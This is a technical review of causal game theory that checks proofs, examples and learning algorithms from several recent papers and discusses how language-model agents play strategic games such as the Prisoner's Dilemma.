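The follower sees x and applies some rule to their own instinct, which leads to action y with some probability q(y | x). The instincts reveal nothing about the hidden variables that affect the rewards, so one can average over those variables separately. The leader's expected reward is

Σ p(x) q(y | x) r_L(x, y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions. The follower's expected reward is the same sum with r_F in place of r_L.

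Two players who ignored their instincts and used random numbers to pick actions with the probabilities p(x) and q(y | x) would get the same expected payoffs. So every L3 strategy is equivalent to a mixed L2 strategy. The same is true of L1 strategies, because following instinct is one of the rules that h can represent.

It remains to compare the result with Stackelberg play. After seeing x, the follower does best by choosing the reply b(x) for which r_F(x, b(x)) is highest. This reply is the same whichever layer produced x. The leader therefore gets

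Σ p(x) r_L(x, b(x)),

which is an average over the leader's possible actions. It cannot be higher than the payoff from the best single action, and the leader can get that payoff with L2. This is the leader's payoff in the Stackelberg equilibrium, so the gain from L1 or L3 is zero.

If two replies are equally good for the follower, the follower could let the leader's layer decide between them. The leader still cannot gain if the Stackelberg equilibrium breaks ties in the leader's favour, as it does under the definition in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bosansky, Branzei and colleagues, 2015). Total welfare can change if the leader is also indifferent, but only because the players have moved from one classical equilibrium to another.

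The second condition, that the instincts are independent, matters only if the follower cannot see the leader's action clearly. For example, the couple whose instincts both depend on the weather always meet if they follow their instincts, even if one partner has to choose without knowing where the other has gone. Flipping separate coins would not guarantee this. If the follower sees x exactly, L2 can reproduce any pattern of replies to x, so correlation between the instincts adds nothing.

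If Thumm's games met these conditions, the zero gain was certain before he ran the experiments. He does not report whether the rewards depended on the hidden causes of instinct, and he writes that the implementation is publicly available but gives no link to it. The results suggest that the rewards did not depend on those causes. If they had, the leader's instinct would usually have carried some information about the payoffs, and exactly equal welfare in all 100 games would be surprising.

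In Maiti and colleagues' one-shot game, by contrast, rewards and instincts share hidden causes. Maiti and Bareinboim later allowed for this in their definition of causal Markov games, where any player's reward may depend on the hidden causes of every player's instinct.

### A game in which instinct helps

The following game, built for this purpose, has a hidden common cause. Two drivers reach a fork in the road, one behind the other. Only one road is clear, the left with probability 0.6 and the right with probability 0.4. A hidden variable U is 0 if the left road is clear and 1 if the right road is. Each driver earns 1 by taking the clear road and 0 otherwise. The leader's instinct always equals U, although the leader doesn't know why. The follower has no useful instinct but sees which way the leader turns.

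If both drivers ignore the leader's instinct, each does best by turning left, which is correct 60% of the time. This is the Stackelberg outcome, with a total payoff of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

Now suppose the leader acts on instinct and the follower knows this. The leader always takes the clear road and gets 1. The follower copies the leader and also gets 1, so the total is 2.

The follower's best reply to a right turn depends on the layer behind it:

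| Leader's layer | Leader's turn | Chance that the right road is clear | Follower's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Left | 0% | Left |
| L1 | Right | 100% | Right |
| L2 | Left | 40% | Left |
| L2 | Right | 40% | Left |

If the leader turns right deliberately, the follower should turn left, because the leader has merely picked a road, but if the leader turns right by instinct, the follower should also turn right. So followers can respond differently to the same action depending on which layer produced it.

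This outcome is an S-CNE because the leader gets 1 from L1 and at most 0.6 from L2, and the follower has chosen the best reply in every case. Both players are fully rational, and backward induction works as usual. There is also no limit to how large the gain can be. If the clear road were worth 1,000 to each driver, the total would rise from 1,200 to 2,000.

The follower would copy the leader even without mechanism information, since a follower who knows the game can work out that the leader will use L1. But mechanism information is valuable if the follower can't work out the layer. Suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, the leader has a delivery to make and must turn right. A follower who sees only the turn should still copy it. After a right turn, the chance that the right road is clear is then

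(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.7,

or about 57%. This follower takes the clear road 70% of the time overall. A follower who also knows the layer copies the leader on ordinary days and turns left on delivery days, and is right in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of cases.

Bad instincts can be just as useful. If the leader's instinct always pointed to the blocked road, a leader with L3 could act against it, and a follower who knew this could copy the leader, so the total would again be 2. In Thumm's explanation, leaders with poor instincts fall back on L2, which would yield only 1.2 here.

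The drivers' game is easy because they have no conflict of interest, but the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma also yields a gain when one prisoner leads. In M1, where instincts are always right, if prisoner 1 acts first and follows instinct, prisoner 2 can infer prisoner 1's circumstances from that action and their own circumstances from their own instinct. In each of the four combinations of circumstances, prisoner 2's best reply is to follow instinct too, defecting when their own circumstances are bad and cooperating when they are good. Both prisoners then get 0, the highest payoff available, whereas both get −1.92 in the Stackelberg equilibrium of the classical game.

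Neither example requires anyone to act against their own interest. Thumm's experiments may indicate that instincts without information about the payoffs are useless, but the proof above already establishes this. The experiments do not support his claim about rational choice in general.

### The complexity claim

Thumm also claims that computing an S-CNE is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes.

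In the proof, Thumm tries to turn a known PSPACE-complete problem into a leader-follower game. The problem is to decide whether a logical statement like this one is true: there is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂ such that, for every y₂, a given formula holds. Such statements can alternate between "there is" and "for every" any number of times. In the game, the leader sets the x variables and the follower sets the y variables.

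His model has only two stages, so the leader has to set every x before the follower sets any y. This can change the answer. For example, the statement that there is an x₁ such that, for every y₁, there is an x₂ equal to y₁ is true, because x₂ can depend on y₁. In the two-stage game, the leader must choose x₂ first and the follower can then pick a different value for y₁, so the leader loses even though the statement is true.

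With only one alternation, the construction could at most show that the problem is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most experts believe is smaller than PSPACE. Even this requires a follower who wants the formula to be false. Thumm sets the payoffs to 1 if the formula holds and 0 otherwise, without giving the follower the opposite goal. If both players receive this payoff, the follower will help the leader.

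Thumm further claims that if the causal model has no cycles, the problem belongs to NP, a class that most experts also believe to be smaller than PSPACE. But one can evaluate a logical formula step by step from the values of its variables, without any cycles. Thumm's construction would therefore produce a model without cycles, and his two claims could both be true only if NP and PSPACE were the same class.

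The other half of the proof, which is meant to show that polynomial memory is enough, counts the players' options incorrectly. Thumm gives a leader with k actions 3k choices, k in each of three layers. But L3 contains kᵏ rules, as in the one-shot game. A leader with five actions therefore has at least 3,125 options, not 15, and a leader with 20 actions has about 10²⁶.

A follower can avoid checking every rule by choosing an action separately for each instinct. This shortcut does not generally work for a leader, because the follower draws conclusions from the leader's action. What the follower can infer from a right turn depends on all the instincts that would have led the leader to turn right, so the leader has to consider the rule as a whole.

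Thumm reports that exact computation took 0.14 seconds on average with two actions per player and 12.8 seconds with five, while an approximate method took 142 seconds with 20. He also gives a median of 0.09 seconds for exact computation with up to five actions, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. His stated running time for the exact method and the steps of the approximate one both involve going through pairs of a layer and an action. But an L3 choice that prescribes the same action whatever the instinct is just an L2 action. If the experiments treated each L3 option as a single action, they never gave a leader the option of opposing an instinct.

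## 2026: causal games over many moves

In March 2026, four months after Thumm's paper, Maiti and Bareinboim's *Sequential Causal Games* extended causal games to any finite number of moves. In May, their *Learning in Causal Markov Games* added algorithms that learn such games from experience. Maiti and Bareinboim report large benefits from causal reasoning in both papers, whereas Thumm found none in any test.

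### From actions to policies

A player who moves several times needs a policy, which is a plan that gives an action for every situation the player may face. The state is whatever the player can observe when making a decision. Each kind of action now becomes a kind of policy:

- An L1 policy follows instinct at every decision.
- An L2 policy picks an action based on the state and ignores instinct.
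- An L3 policy picks an action based on both the state and the instinct, so that X = σ(S, X′).

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of L3 policy for a single decision-maker. With several players, one player's move can change the state another player sees, and therefore that player's instinct.

There are far more L3 policies than L2 policies. For a single decision with two actions and three possible states, an L2 policy picks an action for each state, so there are 2³ = 8 L2 policies. An L3 policy picks an action for each of the six combinations of state and instinct, so there are 2⁶ = 64.

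The layer selection game also extends to games over many moves. Before the first move, each player picks L1, L2, both, or L3 for the whole game. Under Maiti and Bareinboim's definition, choosing both L1 and L2 allows only policies that follow instinct throughout and policies that ignore it throughout, although they write that a player with both can switch flexibly between ways of reasoning. A player who wants to follow instinct in the first round and ignore it in the second needs L3.

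### Two siblings and two gifts

The main new example is a sharing game. Two siblings receive a pair of wrapped gifts. The older one proposes a split, which can be 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2, with the older sibling's share first. The younger one then accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Each sibling has an even chance of liking what is inside, independently of the other, and their enjoyment depends on this:

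| Gifts received | Payoff if the sibling would like them | Payoff if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 |

The rows average 0, 1 and 2. Siblings who ignore their hunches therefore play the classical sharing game, in which each gift is worth 1.

But the size and weight of the parcels give the siblings hunches. The older one's instinct is to propose 2–0 if the gifts would please him and 0–2 if they would not. The younger one's instinct is to accept 2–0 in any case, and to accept other splits only if the gifts would please her. If both follow their instincts, there are four equally likely cases:

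| Older would like the gifts | Younger would like the gifts | Proposal | Reply | Payoffs (older, younger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2–0 | Accepts | 6, −1 |
| Yes | No | 2–0 | Accepts | 6, 1 |
| No | Yes | 0–2 | Accepts | 1, 6 |
| No | No | 0–2 | Refuses | 1, 1 |

The older sibling averages 3.5 and the younger averages (−1 + 1 + 6 + 1)/4 = 1.75. Maiti and Bareinboim also give 3.5 for the older sibling, but give 1.25 for the younger. Their sum omits one of the two cases worth 1, and the remaining terms give 1.5, not 1.25.

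The paper compares this with (1, 1), which it describes as the best the siblings can get in a Nash equilibrium, but the classical game has other equilibria. The younger sibling gets 0 whether she accepts or refuses a 2–0 proposal, so either reply is credible. If she would accept, the older one proposes 2–0 and the payoffs are (2, 0). If she would refuse, he proposes 1–1 and they get (1, 1). She could also obtain (0, 2) by threatening to refuse everything except 0–2, but that threat is not credible. No equilibrium gives the siblings more than 2 in total, compared with 5.25 when they follow their instincts.

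Following instinct is also a best response for both siblings. When the younger sibling is offered one or two gifts, her instinct indicates whether she would like them, so she should accept exactly when her instinct is to accept. When the older sibling's instinct is to propose 2–0, doing so yields 6, while 1–1 yields 1 on average and 0–2 yields −1. When his instinct is to propose 0–2, doing so yields 1, while 1–1 yields 0 and 2–0 yields −2.

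As in the classical game, there is a further equilibrium in which the younger sibling would refuse 2–0. The older one then proposes 1–1 if he would like the gifts and 0–2 if he would not. Comparing like with like gives:

| Reply to 2–0 | Both ignore instinct | Both use instinct |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 2, 0 | 3.5, 1.75 |
| Refuse | 1, 1 | 1, 2.75 |

Using instinct helps at least one sibling in each row and harms neither. (At one point, Maiti and Bareinboim write that instinct serves both siblings badly and that doing the opposite would give them 0 each. These remarks fit the prisoners of M2, not the siblings. If the older sibling swapped 2–0 and 0–2 and the younger one reversed her replies, they would get 0 and −0.75.)

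### Shorter descriptions

A causal game can be exponentially smaller than the equivalent game tree. Maiti and Bareinboim prove that every finite tree has an equivalent causal game whose size is at most proportional to the tree's, if the players have perfect recall and the analyst writes the equations compactly.

Suppose that in each round the state takes one of two values and two players each choose between two actions. A round can then go in eight ways, so ten rounds allow 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion) paths through the tree. The causal game needs a state, two actions and two rewards for each round, or 50 variables for all ten rounds.

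Koller and Milch's 2003 influence diagrams describe the same interaction just as briefly, so the short description does not depend on instincts or hidden common causes. A game with a short description can still be hard to solve, because a good policy may depend on everything that has happened so far.

### Better replies and worse equilibria

Maiti and Bareinboim write in their abstract that counterfactual strategies "weakly dominate standard interventional strategies". This holds for best responses, since the best L3 reply is never worse than the best L2 reply when the other players' policies are fixed.

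It does not hold for equilibrium payoffs, because the other players adjust. In the earlier example, this adjustment lowered Player 1's payoff from 0 to −1. That game counts as a sequential game with one round, so equilibrium payoffs can fall in sequential games too.

### Tit-for-tat against instinct

In the repeated Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, each prisoner's circumstances change at random from round to round. A player's payoff is the average over all rounds. The tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

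Suppose that player 1 uses tit-for-tat in M1, where instincts are always right, and player 2 follows instinct. Player 2 defects in 60% of rounds, so after the first round player 1 does too. But player 1's move reflects player 2's circumstances in the previous round, which are unrelated to anyone's circumstances now. Player 1 might as well defect at random 60% of the time. From the earlier payoffs, player 1 gets −2.40 when defecting against instinct and −5.28 when cooperating, which averages

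0.6 × (−2.40) + 0.4 × (−5.28) = −3.55.

Player 2 gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−0.24) = −0.10. Maiti and Bareinboim report −3.56 and −0.08 because they round the payoffs before averaging. The other matches work out as follows, ignoring the first round:

| Player 1 against player 2 | M1 (instincts always right) | M2 (instincts always wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat | −0.98, −0.98 | −0.98, −0.98 |
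| Tit-for-tat against instinct | −3.55, −0.10 | −1.60, −4.29 |
| Always defect against instinct | −2.40, 0 | 0, −8.88 |
| Instinct against instinct | 0, 0 | −2.42, −2.42 |

In M1, tit-for-tat does even worse than constant defection against an instinctive player. Tit-for-tat usually does well because it rewards cooperation and punishes defection, but this works only if the other player responds to these incentives. An instinctive player defects because of the circumstances and will do so again whatever tit-for-tat does.

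In this match, one player benefits from information about the current round and the other ignores it. Player 1 has accurate instincts in M1 too. If player 1 followed them instead of copying player 2, both players would get 0 instead of −3.55.

### Reading an opponent at poker

Maiti and Bareinboim also tested counterfactual players in Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker played with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip into the pot and receives one card. In the single round of betting, a player may add one more chip, and the other must then match it or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

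The new element is body language, which gives a player a hunch about the opponent's hidden card. The hunch is right 80% of the time. The hidden card is thus a common cause of the hunch and of who wins. Counterfactual players are allowed to use these hunches, but the game-theoretic players they face are not. When the players took turns going first, the counterfactual player steadily won chips from the game-theoretic player.

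A single decision shows where the chips come from. Suppose you hold the queen and decline to bet, and your opponent then bets. In equilibrium, the opponent bets in this position with every king and with a third of all jacks, so the chance of a jack is 25%. Folding costs you 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips against a jack and loses 2 against a king, which averages

0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1.

The two options are equally good, so the opponent's strategy leaves you nothing to exploit. Now suppose that you call only when your hunch points to a jack. You then expect

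0.25 × (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1) + 0.75 × (−0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = −0.55.

The hunch is worth 0.45 chips in this position. Any player who could see the same cue would use it the same way, including a classical player who treated it as an observation. The test therefore measures the value of information that only one side may use, rather than an advantage of causal reasoning over game theory. If both players could use their hunches and took turns going first, their positions would be symmetric, and two equally good players would break even on average.

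### Causal Markov games

A Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, also unfolds over many rounds. All players see a common state, which together with their actions determines the current rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Nothing earlier matters. In *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim add instincts and hidden common causes to this model. For player i in round t, the equations are

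- Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₁, Uₜ₋₁, noise) for the state;
- X′ᵢₜ = fᵢ(Sₜ, Uᵢₜ) for the instinct;
- Yᵢₜ = gᵢ(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ, noise) for the reward.

Xₜ is the list of all players' actions. Uᵢₜ is the hidden cause of player i's instinct, and Uₜ is the list of these causes for all players. A hidden cause can affect instinct, rewards and the next state.

The siblings and prisoners have no lasting state, but a small addition to the prisoners' game creates one. Suppose that the prisoners of M1 play two rounds, and that the courts double all penalties in the second round if they punished anyone in the first. If both prisoners follow their instincts, nobody is ever punished and the courts stay lenient. If both always defect, each gets −1.92 in the first round. In 48% of cases, the prisoners have different circumstances and one of them is punished, which doubles the penalties. Each prisoner's total is then

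−1.92 − 1.92 × (1 + 0.48) = −4.76

on average. Among fixed actions, defecting is still the better choice in both rounds. It also makes stricter courts less likely, whatever the other prisoner does.

An onlooker in M1 would never see the courts become stricter after mutual defection, because when both prisoners defect on impulse, both have bad circumstances. An experimenter who assigned mutual defection would see the courts become stricter 48% of the time. The hidden circumstances therefore distort what an onlooker learns about the next state as well as about the rewards.

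Maiti and Bareinboim assume that the hidden variables are independent and that new ones are drawn every round. In any given state, players therefore can't infer anything about each other's instincts from their own. The couple whose instincts both depended on the weather would not fit this model unless the weather were part of the state. The assumption also makes the game easier to solve, because earlier rounds don't help predict the future once one knows the state and everyone's instincts, so one can work backwards from the last round.

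The solution is a counterfactual-policy equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching to another L3 policy. Maiti and Bareinboim call it a causal Nash equilibrium, although players do not choose a layer beforehand and so cannot give up L3 in games where it does harm.

Maiti and Bareinboim prove, as Maiti and colleagues did for one-shot games, that one classical Markov game can correspond to a world where following instinct does better than the equilibrium and to another where it does worse. In their March proof, one player gets a bonus for following an instinct that has the same probabilities as the player's equilibrium strategy. They acknowledge that the bonus disappears if that strategy always prescribes the same action. The May proof avoids this by making the instinct a random choice between two actions. It then adjusts the other players' rewards to keep their payoffs at the equilibrium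 level, but the adjustment doesn't account for the fact that the random choices can lead to different states, with different rewards later. Including the value of later rounds in the adjustment would repair the proof.

### Learning when instincts come to light

Maiti and Bareinboim give two algorithms for learning these equilibria. The first, CNash-VI-FO, assumes that each player sees only its own instinct before acting, but that everybody's instincts become known at the end of the round. It repeatedly plays the game from start to finish, and each complete play is called an episode. In every episode, the algorithm does the following:

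1. It estimates the rewards and the probabilities of the next state for every combination of state, instincts and actions it has seen.
2. It calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each combination. The two are far apart for combinations it has rarely seen.
3. Working backwards from the last round, it solves a Bayesian game at each state, with the players' instincts as their types.
4. It plays the resulting policies and adds what happens to its records.

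At the end, it returns the policies for which the optimistic and pessimistic values were closest. The optimistic values lead the players to try combinations they know little about.

To reach an equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, a number of episodes proportional to

H⁴ S² A³ / ε²

is enough, apart from a logarithmic factor. H is the number of rounds, S is the number of states, and A is the product of the players' numbers of actions. The corresponding bound for ordinary Markov games contains A instead of A³. The extra factor of A² arises because the algorithm treats each combination of state and instincts as a separate state. This multiplies the number of states by A, and that number is squared in the bound. (The printed proof arrives at H³ and then adds another factor of H by a separate argument, but its own steps give H⁴ directly.)

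For two prisoners with two actions each, A is 4 and the extra factor is 16. For three players with five actions each, A is 125 and the extra factor is 15,625. Maiti and Bareinboim suggest that a more careful analysis could save one factor of A, because the next round's instincts depend only on the next state and the algorithm could estimate them separately. The bound counts only episodes, not the computing time needed to solve a Bayesian game at each state.

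### Learning when instincts stay hidden

The second algorithm, CNash-VI-NO, is for two players who never see each other's instincts. It extends the one-shot method of Maiti and colleagues to many rounds. After many episodes of random play, the algorithm separates the recorded outcomes into components, one for each instinct that player 2 might have had. It then builds a model of the game from these components and solves it.

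Maiti and Bareinboim prove that the possible gain from deviating shrinks to zero as the number of random episodes grows, but they give no bound on how many episodes this takes. The theorem assumes that a procedure exists for separating the components. Their main condition is that the outcome distributions for player 2's different instincts are linearly independent, so none is a weighted sum of the others.

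That condition is not enough. Suppose player 2 has two equally likely instincts, and the next state is either A or B. In one world, the first instinct always leads to A and the second always leads to B. In another, the first leads to A 90% of the time and the second leads to A 10% of the time. Both worlds meet the condition, and in both, player 1 sees A and B equally often, so it cannot tell them apart from the next states alone, however long it watches. Rewards that are either 0 or 1 cause the same problem.

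Separation is possible if each of player 2's instincts produces a different, predictable reward, because player 1 can then sort the rounds by reward. The Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, which Maiti and Bareinboim used for their test, is close to this case. After 100,000 rounds of random play in M1, they had the learned policy play 10,000 rounds against tit-for-tat and 10,000 against constant defection. The learner's total stayed near zero, while the opponents' totals were about −35,000 and −23,000, close to the −35,500 and −24,000 that the averages above predict.

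The test hardly depends on inferring the opponent's instincts. In M1, following instinct is best against a player who ignores the current circumstances, whether that player cooperates or defects. A learner could have discovered this by averaging its rewards separately for each of its instincts, as in the casino.

### Neural networks in the wind

For larger problems, Maiti and Bareinboim give a neural network the agent's instinct as an additional input. They tested this in two simulated tasks where agents move in two dimensions. In the cooperative task, three agents try to cover three targets without colliding. In the mixed task, two "good" agents try to get close to a secret goal and keep an adversary away from it.

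Gusts of wind are the hidden common cause. In calm weather, a gust has a 5% chance of starting at each step, and it lasts six steps. It pushes the targets and blanks out everything the agents normally see. During a gust, each causal agent receives a signal for the move that leads most directly to its target, while ordinary agents receive nothing. In the mixed task, only the good agents can receive the signal.

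Maiti and Bareinboim trained each set of agents for about 50,000 episodes and then evaluated it on 300 new ones, with the same wind for both sets. In the cooperative task, the average reward per agent was −24.00 with the signal and −31.93 without it, a gain of 7.93. In the mixed task, the good agents averaged 26.88 with the signal and 5.86 without it, a gain of 21.01 before rounding. The gains depended on the number of gusts in an episode:

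| Gusts | Cooperative task: episodes | Cooperative task: gain per agent | Mixed task: episodes | Mixed task: gain per good agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 7.06 | 9 | 3.09 |
| 1 | 79 | 7.74 | 24 | 5.02 |
| 2 | 93 | 7.76 | 92 | 11.02 |
| 3 or more | 99 | 8.49 | 175 | 29.39 |

In the mixed task, the gain grows with the wind, as one would expect if the signal helps. In the cooperative task, the causal agents are still ahead by 7.06 when there are no gusts. The signal stays blank throughout those episodes, so information received during the evaluation can't explain the lead. Perhaps the signal helped the agents learn better general habits during training, or perhaps that training run happened to go well.

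Maiti and Bareinboim trained each set of agents once, with a single random seed, so the results do not show how much the gain would vary between training runs. They report that both average gains are highly significant, but their calculation covers only variation between evaluation episodes.

The signal is also an unusual instinct because it depends only on the state. In the equations of a causal Markov game, all players can see the state, and an instinct is useful only because it also depends on a hidden cause. Here the simulator computes the signal from the true positions of the agents and targets, which it hides from the ordinary agents. A player who could see the state would learn nothing new from the signal. It works as a backup sensor for agents that have lost their view. One could give it to an ordinary agent as part of its observations without changing the network.

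An earlier run of the mixed task, which used a different training method called MAPPO, had the opposite result. After enough training, the good agents did better without the signal than with it. Maiti and Bareinboim attribute this to the signal making the good agents predictable, which the adversary learned to exploit. If they are right, the run is a practical example of extra options hurting a player because an opponent adapts. They suggest that their main method avoided the problem because it also trains on stored past experience, which slows the adversary's adaptation.

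### Why these results differ from Thumm's

Neither 2026 paper cites Thumm, but the gift-sharing game is a leader-follower game of the kind he studied. The older sibling moves first, and the younger one sees the proposal. In the Stackelberg equilibrium, the payoffs are (2, 0), for a total of 2. When both siblings use their instincts, which is a best response for each, the total is 5.25. The game is a counterexample to Thumm's claim that causal reasoning gives no advantage when players choose rational best responses.

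The results differ mainly because the instincts in Maiti and Bareinboim's examples carry information about the rewards. The older sibling's instinct depends on whether he would like the gifts, each prisoner's on the circumstances that set the sentence, and the poker player's on the opponent's card. In Thumm's games, probably neither player's instinct carried such information, and the proof in the previous section shows that a visible leader's instinct cannot produce a gain in that case.

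The papers also measure success differently. Thumm adds up both players' payoffs in equilibrium. Maiti and Bareinboim mostly report how one counterfactual player does against an opponent who may not use instinct. By Thumm's measure, the gain in poker is zero, because one player wins what the other loses. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in M1, two tit-for-tat players together get −1.96. If one switches to instinct, that player's payoff rises from −0.98 to −0.10, but the total falls to −3.65.

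## What the equilibrium concepts imply for AI agents

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. It calculates the probability of every possible next piece and uses those probabilities to draw one at random. It can play a game if somebody describes the rules to it and a second program carries out the move it writes. Maiti and Bareinboim mention language-model agents as an application, and Thumm draws conclusions about them, but the experiments in both papers use other kinds of programs.

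### Three kinds of action for a language model

The kinds of action in a causal game seem to translate easily:

| Kind of action | What a language-model agent would do |
|---|---|
| Natural (L1) | Answer at once and carry out the answer |
| Interventional (L2) | Compare the payoffs and take the best action, whatever the immediate answer would have been |
| Counterfactual (L3) | Record the immediate answer, then apply a rule to it, such as "do the opposite" |

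Counterfactual actions are easier to arrange for software than for people. In the casino example, a gambler who expects to be stopped may form different intentions. But a model that receives the same text as usual and remembers nothing from earlier rounds cannot tell that another program is intercepting its answers.

It is less clear which of a model's answers counts as its instinct. Maiti and colleagues define an instinct as the final choice before acting, so a model that reasons for a page and then writes "defect" has an instinct to defect. Telling a model to optimise would therefore produce a different L1 action, not an L2 action. Under this definition, an L2 action requires something to set the move regardless of what the model writes. Treating the model's first answer as its instinct is closer to the everyday meaning of the word, but that answer may differ from the final choice.

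Looking inside the model does not settle the matter. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) estimated what a small model, Llama-3-8B, would answer if its calculation stopped before the last of its 32 layers. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players had defected so far, the first 24 layers favoured defection. The probability of cooperation then rose to 95% in the second-last layer and fell to 39% in the last. Only the last figure describes a choice the model could carry out, so only it fits the definition of Maiti and colleagues.

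An instinct must also carry information to be useful. In most laboratory games with language models, the instructions contain the full payoff table, and the payoffs depend only on the moves. The random draws that produce the text are unrelated to the payoffs. An agent in such a game therefore gains nothing by consulting its instinct, unless the instinct carries information about the other player's move.

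Outside the laboratory, an agent's first answer may be more informative. Suppose an agent negotiates by email, and a phrase in a message both influences its first answer and reveals how much the other side would pay. If the agent's decision rule uses only a payoff table, the phrase is a hidden common cause. A rule that drew every correct conclusion from the emails would not need the first answer. But a model may respond well to a phrase without being able to use it in explicit reasoning. The first answer would then help because the model's reasoning is limited, which is close to what Simon meant by bounded rationality.

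### Answering at once and reasoning first

None of the experiments described here tests a counterfactual action directly. Several compare quick answers with reasoned ones. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players start with 100 points each. A player can keep the points or give them to the other, who then receives double. Li and Shirado ran each model 100 times:

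| Model without explicit reasoning | Times it gave | Reasoning counterpart | Times it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 |

In the first three rows, the two models also differ in their training. Only the last row compares a model with itself, and the difference there is small.

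However, reasoning had a large effect on GPT-4o in a different game. Four players could each contribute 100 points to a fund, which doubled the contributions and divided them equally among all four. A contributor got back only 50 of their own 100 points, so each player would end up with more by keeping them. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered in one step and 33% of the time when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning.

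One version of this experiment resembles a counterfactual action. Li and Shirado showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect and answer again. Its contribution rate fell to about 40%. The rate would have been about 4% if the model had always opposed its first answer and zero if it had always kept its points, so it evidently followed neither rule consistently. No hidden factor affected the payoffs, so the model had none to exploit. A direct test would need a factor that influences both the first answers and the payoffs. It could then use counterfactual randomisation, as in the casino, to measure what the answers are worth.

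Quick answers can still be better for a group. In the two-player game, if both players give with probability c, each has an expected payoff of 100 + 100c points. This is 195 points each for two copies of GPT-4o and 116 for two copies of o1. But if o1 plays GPT-4o, the expected payoff is 274 points for o1 and only 37 for GPT-4o. This is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with no hidden cause. Li and Shirado found the same pattern over ten rounds of the four-player game. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 earned 740, but in mixed groups o1 earned more than GPT-4o. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also reports that reasoning models contribute less than traditional ones in similar games, even when players can join an institution that punishes free-riders.

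Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four models play 50-round games against copies of themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round when asked only for a move, although the instructions named mutual defection as the equilibrium. Llama-3-8B nearly always defected. When the models reasoned step by step before moving, Llama-3-70B switched to defecting in almost every round. The other two large models also defected more often, but their results varied widely between runs.

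The large models' cooperation persisted when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos rescaled the payoffs, but not when they replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels. This fits a natural action better than it fits quantal response, which depends on the size of the payoffs and not on the labels. But wording does not explain all cooperation by language models, since GPT-4o gave its points away in Li and Shirado's experiment even though the choices were called A and B.

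### Does reasoning bring play closer to equilibrium?

In *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 13 games and played each game 30 times. They fitted a formula that combines quantal response with a cognitive hierarchy. Its main parameter, τ, is the average number of steps a player reasons ahead. The formula assumes that a share e^(−τ) of choices comes from level-0 players, who pick at random.

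In a leader-follower game, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its τ from 0.222 to 1.596 and reduced the implied share of random choices from 80% to 20%. The same request lowered DeepSeek-V3's τ from 0.883 to 0.369 and raised the implied share from 41% to 69%. Jia and colleagues tested 13 models with and without this request. In this game, τ was higher with it for four models and lower for nine.

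These figures are less precise than they look because a player's choices also depend on a second parameter, the player's sensitivity to payoffs. In a symmetric game with two actions, the data reduce to a single frequency, which many combinations of the two parameters can fit equally well.

The formula can also score cooperation as poor reasoning. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, players at every level above 0 defect more often than not, so the closest fit for a model that always cooperates is random choice. The reasoning model o1 had the highest τ in the basic zero-sum game, at 4.741, but only 0.143 in the basic mixed-motive game, the category that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its low τ there may reflect deliberate cooperation.

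Training a model to reason seems to have a more consistent effect than prompting it to reason. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) compared three standard models with three reasoning models. In one game, 11 players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level-1 players pick about 33 and level-2 players about 22. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks 0. The reasoning models were on average at least one to two levels deeper than the standard ones.

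A measured level may also reflect a technical fault. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that reasoning models can silently use up their token budget before they finish. An analyst who does not notice may mistake a cut-off answer for a strategic choice.

### Do capable agents learn causes?

To use an instinct well, an agent must know how the instinct relates to the payoffs. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer the agent's choices are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be. This suggests that capable agents will have learned part of what they need to use their instincts well.

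The fork in the road, with a single driver, shows the idea. The right road is again the clear one with probability 0.4. Now suppose that with probability q, which the driver knows, a road crew clears the right road and blocks the left. The right road is then clear with probability

q + 0.4(1 − q),

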